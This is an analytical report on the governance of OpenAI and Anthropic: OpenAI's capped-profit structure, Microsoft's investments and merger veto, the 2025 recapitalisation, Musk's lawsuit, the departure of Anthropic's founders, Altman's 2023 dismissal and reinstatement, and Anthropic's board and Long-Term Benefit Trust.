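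Another part of the charter had the opposite effect. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This committed OpenAI to spending whatever it cost to be there.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money under the control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff in the coming years. Under what it called a "capped-profit" structure, investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond it. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated the limit with each investor and expected later limits to be lower.

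Suppose a fund put $10 million into the first round, with its return capped at $1 billion. If its share of OpenAI's profits eventually came to $400 million, the fund would keep all of it. If the share came to $3 billion, the fund would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. To reach the cap in ten years, the fund's money would have to grow by about 58% a year.

OpenAI later described the cap as a safety measure, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without one it might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. But a cap weakens that incentive only when investors are close to reaching it. In OpenAI's first years of selling products, its investors were still far below their caps and had as much reason to want profits as any other investors, so the cap offered little protection against an early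 launch.

Every investor in OpenAI signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and the paperwork opened with a large purple box stating this. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

According to the New Yorker, Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected that the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit, and notes from the time show him voting against it. But the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember him abstaining.

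### What Microsoft bought

OpenAI said in March 2019 that it would focus exclusively on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. Four months later it announced a deal in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI explained that selling a product was the obvious way to cover costs but would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

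Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It also built supercomputers for OpenAI and provided cloud computing through Azure. In return it got OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive licence to its technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own products. Microsoft made money from OpenAI's payments for Azure, a share of profits, and the return on its investment. Some of the money it invested could therefore come back as cloud fees long before OpenAI made a profit.

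Microsoft's influence grew as well. By the end it could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to Redmondmag's *Nadella testimony sharpens focus on Microsoft role* (2026). That fairly describes its legal position, but a company that supplies the computers and holds an exclusive licence can make many choices difficult for its partner without formal control. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, for example, Microsoft offered jobs to the entire staff.

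Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. Nadella said Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce computing power. GeekWire reported an April 2022 email in which he worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI would become the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computers' software, and Microsoft went on to become the more powerful company. Nadella's fear of a similar outcome helps explain why Microsoft pressed for so much access.

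OpenAI's one important protection was that, under the early agreements, Microsoft had no rights to technology OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. Microsoft's commercial claim would therefore end at about the point where the founders expected the danger to be greatest. But in 2023 the companies agreed to define AGI as a system that could earn $100 billion in profit, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. A system could be very dangerous well before it could earn that much, and Microsoft would still have had its licence.

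### The power to block a merger

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the 2019 deal also let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found the veto provision, which he considered a betrayal of most of the charter. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

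The charter promised assistance and did not mention a merger, but OpenAI said in its March 2019 announcement that, to avoid a race, it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. A merger would keep the promise most fully, because it would put both labs' staff and computers under one management with no reason to race.

If DeepMind had been close to AGI in 2022 and OpenAI's board had trusted it to be careful, Microsoft would have had to let the lab it had funded become part of Google, its competitor, and might have lost its investment. With a veto, Microsoft could have refused. OpenAI could still have stopped training new models or shared its safety research, but these are weaker forms of help, and Microsoft's exclusive licence might have restricted what else OpenAI could share.

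An investor could reasonably want such a veto, since few companies would put in $1 billion if the recipient could give itself away to a competitor the following year. But a veto that protects the investor from that loss conflicts with the clause, which was supposed to work when investors stood to lose. Amodei now runs a rival company and has reasons to tell the story this way, but his main claim is about the text of a contract, which OpenAI or Microsoft could publish if he were wrong.

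OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise of AI far beyond human ability, and the New Yorker suggested that this was arguably the moment to start helping others. Read strictly, the clause applies only if a rival is ahead, and Altman had not conceded that one was. The charter still contains the promise, but OpenAI's newer principles, published in April 2026, do not mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

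### The October 2025 recapitalisation

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, approved the change after negotiating modifications, including some on safety.

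The foundation owns 26% of the company and will get more shares if the company grows enough, according to *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization*. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake at about $130 billion, which implies the whole company is worth $500 billion. Microsoft holds slightly more, at 27%, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*.

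The foundation still has legal control because it appoints the company's board. But The New Yorker found that all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on that board, so in practice the directors who are supposed to restrain the business are mostly the same people who oversee it.

OpenAI has abolished its cap on investors' profits, including Microsoft's. In the earlier example, a fund whose share of profits came to $3 billion would now keep all of it, including the $2 billion that would have gone to the nonprofit. In January 2023, Microsoft's president had told the company's board to expect $92 billion from its $13 billion investment, a return of about seven times. A footnote in his memo described an increase of 20% a year from 2025, which could roughly double that return within four years. If the 20% applied to Microsoft's cap, the cap was already rising quickly before OpenAI abolished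 it.

In exchange, the nonprofit got valuable shares straight away, instead of having to wait until investors reached their caps. Which arrangement is better for it depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If, for illustration, the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $200 billion under the old terms and $312 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old terms and only $1.3 trillion under the new ones. It would get the same amount either way if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion.

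In 2019 OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. If its leaders still believed that in 2025, they gave up most of the nonprofit's share of the value they expected. Taylor, who chairs the board, emphasised that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrives, which is an advantage if it uses them to make AGI safer. But the nonprofit was slow to start. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026, nor of any grants or research it had produced.

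OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. The October deal had extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, through 2032. An amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April made the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products on any company's cloud. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total limit and regardless of technical progress, so AGI no longer affects the payments. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which said it would use large amounts of Amazon's chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). But OpenAI now has more large backers to satisfy, and it has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

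### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had taken his donations for a charity and then enriched themselves. By the trial, his main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He had first asked for more than $100 billion for himself. Three weeks before the trial, he asked the court to give the money to the nonprofit instead, undo the 2025 recapitalisation and remove Altman. Lawyers for OpenAI (2026) called the change a "legal ambush".

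In January 2026 the judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had promised to keep the nonprofit structure. Musk's evidence included a line from Brockman's private journal about assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.

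OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had put no restrictions on his donations, had joined the talks about a for-profit company, and had wanted to control it. Sutskever testified that he knew of no promise to Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Musk admitted receiving the capped-profit terms and said that a capped profit did not violate the nonprofit's goal. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Gonzalez Rogers had called it "a toss-up" in an earlier ruling whether a charitable trust existed.

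On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, which left all of this unsettled. Their finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. OpenAI had argued that the first claim was too late because any harm took place before 5 August 2021. Its lawyers could point to a tweet from September 2020 in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that he reached his conclusion about OpenAI only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

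The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promises. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported. xAI's July 2026 appeal to the same court belongs to a separate case about trade secrets. Even if Musk wins his appeal, the ruling will probably address only the question of timing, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

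### Could a nonprofit have paid for the research?

OpenAI argues that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The funding figures partly support this. If Musk's $38 million was about 60% of early funding, the total was about $63 million. Microsoft's first investment alone was about 16 times that amount, and its three investments together were about 200 times as much. Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to fund OpenAI at the time. He had an interest in saying so, but Musk, now a fierce critic of OpenAI, also accepted in 2017 that it might need a for-profit arm.

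OpenAI also considered government funding. According to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up with China. Executives also discussed a "countries plan", in which nations would compete to fund OpenAI for fear of being left out. They dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, and Brockman says he was never serious about it. These were poor alternatives, and a government paying billions would probably have wanted some control too.

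So OpenAI very likely needed investors to stay at the frontier. It's harder to show that it needed to accept these terms. In 2019 it had little bargaining power, and Microsoft might have walked away if it had been refused a veto over mergers. By 2025 OpenAI was one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and it had raised $13 billion from Microsoft with a profit cap in place. It may still have needed to remove the cap to raise the much larger sums it wanted next. The best evidence for that would be investors who refused to invest while the cap remained, and the trial ended without a finding on the question.

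The argument also holds only if OpenAI had to build AGI itself. Under its charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that was safe and benefited everyone. A nonprofit with tens of millions of dollars could not have matched Google's computing power, but it could have paid for a good deal of safety research and offered the results to whichever lab was ahead.

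## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI?

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. He said he wanted something like a lab that did mostly safety research and only a little selling. He and some of his colleagues then founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investors.

There are four main explanations for the split: OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, disagreement about safety, distrust of OpenAI's leaders, and a struggle over power and credit. Distrust of Sam Altman is the best supported, and the Microsoft deal added to it. But Amodei's quarrels with OpenAI's leaders began before Microsoft invested, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

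### Who left

OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December. It credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, its models for generating text, and with setting the direction of research alongside Ilya Sutskever. His younger sister Daniela had managed engineers, recruited staff and led the language project with the researcher Alec Radford. Her last post was vice-president of safety and policy, according to the investment site InterCapital.

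Nearly a dozen other employees went with them, according to Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, whose 2026 article To Vima republished. Seven people count as Anthropic's co-founders. Besides the Amodeis, they are:

- Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper
- Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power
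- Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks
- Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director

The people who left were worried about powerful AI, but they had also done a great deal to build it, so the split was not simply between a safety team and a product team. Amodei described his group's work at OpenAI as a combination of safety and scaling. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, notes that several techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects, including scaling laws and training models on human feedback.

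### Evidence from the time and later accounts

The documents that date from the period, or appear to, are OpenAI's announcement, an email from Altman to the board, a set of peer reviews, Amodei's private notes, and a memo he wrote as he was leaving. OpenAI published the announcement, but the others are known mainly from the excerpts journalists chose to print.

The interviews came later, when the people involved were running rival companies. Both companies filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public. Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic's brand strategy, as described internally, is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Anthropic therefore benefits financially from a story in which its founders left on principle, while a story about egos would suit OpenAI.

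### The Microsoft deal

Anthropic's founders left after differences over OpenAI's direction following Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, according to two people familiar with the split. They were cited in an early press report that Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes.

Amodei rejected this explanation in November 2024. "People say we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft. False," he said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, though he added that there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal. He also denied leaving over commercialisation, pointing out that he had helped build and commercialise GPT-3.

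The New Yorker's April 2026 article, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that the Microsoft deal mattered more than this. The deal let Microsoft block mergers, which undercut the merge-and-assist clause, the part of the charter Amodei had most wanted to protect. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. The magazine drew on Amodei's notes, but it presents this line as a recollection, so he may have said it years later. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the veto existed when confronted about it, but Altman says he doesn't remember the confrontation.

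The denial and the complaint can both be true. Amodei objected to the veto and to what he saw as Altman's dishonesty about it, but he could have done so and still wanted Microsoft's investment. He found the veto in June 2019, accepted a promotion that November, and stayed for another year, which suggests that the veto alone didn't drive him out.

Still, Amodei's flat "false" is misleading if it suggests that the deal had little to do with his leaving. *Gods and Demons* counts Altman's lack of openness about the deal among the behaviour Amodei found alarming and immoral. Amodei also had a reason to play the deal down in 2024. Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google by then, and if he had said he left OpenAI over a big investor's influence, he would have had to explain why his own investors were different. The deal probably mattered mostly because it damaged his trust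 in Altman.

### Disagreement about safety

When Anthropic was two years old, Amodei explained his departure from OpenAI mostly in terms of ideas. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he had wanted to build a more trusted model. UWCISA's *The Rift That Built a Rival* (2026) reprints a passage from his Fortune interview in which he said that, after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers used more computing power. The group also believed that scaling was not enough and that models needed alignment, meaning work to make them act as people intend.

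Amodei and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had disagreed about how to handle AI since before Amodei joined. In early 2016 they argued about it at the San Francisco house that Amodei shared with his sister and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman thought AI's makers had to tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as how fast AI was advancing. Brockman concluded that Amodei wanted to keep the public in the dark, and it isn't obvious which of them was being more responsible.

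Their disagreement in 2017 was more serious. An adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. This gave Brockman the idea for the "countries plan", in which OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting, according to Hagey and Jin.

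People who stayed at OpenAI also saw the split as a matter of principle. Many of them took it as a rebuke of Altman's approach, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

The main weakness of this explanation is that Amodei himself now says it is not enough. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, he said that he and OpenAI's leaders had valid disagreements about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He pointed out that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. When Fridman and Chang asked him why he had left, he didn't name any safety decision that OpenAI had got wrong.

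He told Fridman that safety should be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". OpenAI's leaders officially agreed that safety mattered, but he doubted whether they meant it.

### Distrust of Altman and Brockman

Amodei told Chang that it becomes very hard to keep working with people you think are dishonest and have different motives from the ones they claim.

One source of this distrust was a promise Altman made in early 2018, more than a year before the Microsoft deal. Elon Musk had just left, and Altman and Amodei agreed that staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman agreed. Amodei later learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him (Altman) if he did the job badly.

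Altman, Brockman and Sutskever confirmed to the New Yorker that they had such a pact, though Brockman called it informal and said Altman had insisted on it for unselfish reasons. The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, since the power to dismiss a chief executive isn't the same as running the company. But a chief executive has to keep the people who can fire him happy, and Amodei had stayed on the understanding that Brockman and Sutskever would not have that kind of power.

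A worse row came a few months after Amodei's promotion. Altman summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. He said he had heard this from another senior executive. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. Altman told the New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior". The Journal and the New Yorker both report the story, but they may both have got it from the Amodeis or people close to them.

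Amodei's private notes contain the line "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", according to Tech Brew. If he wrote it before he left, it is the best evidence that the founders left because of Sam Altman, since Amodei had no company of his own to promote at the time. Sutskever came to a similar view of Altman in 2023, while still at OpenAI, and the New Yorker notes that he and Amodei had never been close friends. The magazine's reporters, who spoke to more than a hundred people, told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found many smaller incidents that added up, but no single piece of conclusive evidence.

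Dario Amodei's account of leaving OpenAI has become harsher over time. When he told staff that he was leaving, he thanked Altman and said that they all shared the same goal. In March 2022, Daniela Amodei said the founders had wanted to gather a group for a "focused kind of research bet". In 2024, Dario told Fridman that he didn't want to talk about anyone else's vision. By 2026, he was telling Chang about "disturbing patterns of behavior" and dishonesty.

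His language may have become harsher because rivalry soured his memory, or because he stopped being polite. People rarely criticise their boss when they leave, and the private notes make politeness the more likely explanation for his early restraint, though rivalry could well have strengthened his later language. Altman has been milder in public. He has said that he mostly trusts Anthropic as a company despite his differences with it, according to Bloomberg's programme *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026).

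### Power and credit

The fight over the language project began after Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT models. Brockman wanted to work on them, and Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him away. Altman lobbied for Brockman, while Daniela offered to step down as the project's co-lead if she had to let him in. At a staff meeting, Amodei listed reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Brockman stayed off the project, but Radford was mortified that the executives were using his preferences in their fight.

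Amodei also felt that he wasn't getting enough credit. He told people that Altman underplayed his role. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, since Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama.

In November 2019 Altman tried to settle things. He told the board by email that Amodei would become vice-president of research, report directly to him, and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in", which suggests there had already been trouble.

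By March 2020 relations among the executives were so bad that Altman asked them to review one another. Brockman wrote a long review accusing Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman read it beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the quarrel grew so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. Hagey and Jin don't say whether the processes were safety checks or ordinary approvals, so it is unclear whether the quarrel was partly about safety or only about who had authority over what.

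Late in 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

Most of the incidents in the Journal's account concern who was in charge and who got the credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* nevertheless treats the account as good support for the claim that the founders left over safety, with personal slights and power struggles as additional factors.

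Amodei's desire for more authority could still have come from concern about safety, since anyone who believes that AGI could be catastrophic has a good reason to want authority over how their company builds it. Reporting to the board, whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit, would have made his research less dependent on Altman's plans. Reporting to it would also have given Amodei a great deal of power, under a board that included Karnofsky, by then his brother-in-law. The podcast and the meeting with Obama, however, had no obvious connection to safety.

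All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still at the company in June 2026, while OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid. This is some evidence that the Amodeis were not simply difficult colleagues, since one would then expect similar fights at Anthropic. However, the seven had chosen one another, and the company's high value gave them a reason to stay.

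After dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Amodei in charge. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about it. By then OpenAI had taken far more of Microsoft's money than when Amodei left. If Microsoft had been his main objection, working with OpenAI should have appealed to him less than before. But Altman was now out and Amodei would be running the company, so the excitement fits both distrust of Altman and a wish for control.

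### The memo on market and public-good companies

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo describing two types of AI company. A market company tries to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

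In economics, a public good is something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it, such as a lighthouse. Companies tend to produce too few public goods because they can't charge everyone who benefits. Safety research is often a public good. If a lab finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users and publishes the method, its competitors can use it for free.

The published summary of the memo doesn't specify what the percentages measure. If they referred to spending, a lab spending $100 million a year would put $75 million into public-good work and $25 million into products. If they referred to the company's aims, almost any budget could be consistent with them. A model like GPT-3 is also hard to classify, because researchers can study its safety while customers pay to use it.

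The memo still shows that Amodei was thinking about the balance between products and research as he was leaving. OpenAI's announcement supports this, since it said the departing group's new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, a service that let other companies build on its models, only months earlier. Amodei wanted a company to be 25% market, so he didn't object to selling things as such, but to how much of OpenAI's effort the selling would take up. That fits what he later told Fridman.

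But a person who has already decided to leave has good reason to describe his disagreement as one of principle. The memo can't show whether he would have stayed if OpenAI had had the same commercial plans but a chief executive he trusted.

### How far does the split fit the pattern?

The order of events fits the pattern. OpenAI accepted investment from Microsoft, Microsoft gained a veto that weakened one of OpenAI's main safety promises, and some of the people most worried about AI left to found a new lab. That lab soon needed billions of dollars too.

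The link between commercial pressure and the founders' departure is weaker than the order of events suggests. Amodei first thought of quitting in 2017, when OpenAI had no outside shareholders. That year Musk, then its main donor, asked Brockman and Sutskever to list every employee's contributions, and OpenAI went on to fire between 10% and 20% of its staff of 60. One of those fired later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei was horrified and thought the firings needlessly cruel. Pressure from a funder therefore contributed to the early quarrels, but Musk was donating to a charity and wasn't looking for a return.

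Commercial pressure probably deepened a rift that already existed. Without the Microsoft deal, Amodei would have had one less reason to distrust Altman and perhaps less to complain about in his memo, but the conflicting promises of 2018, the accusation of plotting and the feud with Brockman would have remained. Amodei's own account suggests that he could have lived with the disagreements about safety if he had still trusted Altman.

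What happened at OpenAI after the split fits the pattern better. When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, it said it would integrate research, product and safety more closely. It put Mira Murati, who had led the launch of its first commercial product, in charge of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called making AI safer a key part of her job. This looks like an early step towards absorption, the loss of a safety group's separate authority, because the executive responsible for safety was now also responsible for releasing products. Murati may still have been willing to hold back an unsafe product.

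## Can a board, charter or trust overrule investors?

A company's rules can give its board the legal right to make decisions such as who runs the company. But for those decisions to last, the board needs the cooperation of staff, who can resign, and suppliers, who can cut the company off. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and no investor had a vote on it, but the board reinstated him within five days.

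A board can have the formal power to overrule investors, but it is much less certain that it could do so in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules since 2023, and directors at both can choose to put safety ahead of profit. But both companies still depend on employees who own shares, a few suppliers of computing power, and whoever provides the next round of capital.

### The board that dismissed Altman

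In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors and can sue them. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders above it, and its directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose. Usually only another director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review article. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

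The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

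In the deposition in which he described the merger talks with Anthropic, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the outside directors. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a separate memo about Brockman.

Most of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the stories with the people they concerned. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

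### Five days

Before the next working day began in California, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, a figure that matches the "700+" in teaching slides on company law by Gadinis (2026). Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

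The letter also complained that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was legally defensible, because a charity that exists to make AGI benefit humanity could decide that it would do more good by closing than by carrying on. But if OpenAI had closed, the same researchers would have gone on building the same kind of models at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and no nonprofit board would have supervised them.

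Employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that after the dismissal, investors began to pull out of such sales and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. The Thrive sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could sell them for about $2.8 million.

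Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

### Was it money, or a badly explained quarrel about honesty?

Many people concluded that financial pressure had overridden safety oversight. Others thought the board had acted because it didn't trust Altman and then lost because it explained itself badly.

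The evidence suggests that the board dismissed Altman over his honesty rather than over safety. The announcement was about candour, and the memo accused him of dishonesty and bad management, not of releasing a dangerous model. Emmett Shear, whom the board hired as interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. OpenAI's new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new directors had reason to want a finding that let everyone move on, but Shear had no such reason when he gave much the same account.

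Honesty and safety are hard to separate, though, because outside directors who meet a few times a year learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If that's right, they couldn't oversee safety properly while he was in charge, even if no particular launch worried them.

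Money better explains why Altman's dismissal failed, but it was not the only reason. Many employees liked him, nobody had told them what he had done wrong, and they could see hundreds of colleagues signing the letter. Signing also carried little risk once Microsoft had promised to match their pay. If share values were the main motive, employees with few shares should have been less willing to sign, but no published count compares the signatories' holdings with those of employees who refused.

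Publishing the memo might not have been enough for the board to win. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and Sutskever had written it up, yet both signed the letter. Other employees might have reacted differently, and the board might have held out against 300 signatures, but it could hardly hold out against 700 when Microsoft was offering all of them jobs. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

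### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic's founders tried to solve the same problem with a different structure. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

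This law gives directors a lot of freedom. Gadinis writes that the legal form "widens the freedom to choose" but never guarantees what directors will choose. If Anthropic's board delayed a model for six months of extra testing, a shareholder who sued over the lost sales would probably lose, because Delaware courts don't second-guess careful decisions by directors without a conflict of interest. A shareholder who sued on behalf of humanity over an equally careful decision to skip the testing would probably lose for the same reason. Members of the public can't sue under this law. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock can, and they are less likely than others to object to the company making too much money.

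The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to put the right people in charge of that choice. It owns a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. Anthropic says they choose new trustees themselves, in consultation with the company. They also advise the board, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could only warn the directors and, if that failed, replace the ones they had appointed.

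In early October 2026, directors elected by Anthropic's trust did not hold a majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats elected by common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so he would have decided the outcome if the trust's three directors had voted to delay a launch and the other three had voted against the delay. The trust could have prevented such a tie by filling its empty seat.

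#### Who can change the trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the trust explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees, and said that the required majority would grow over time because the need for commitment would increase as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

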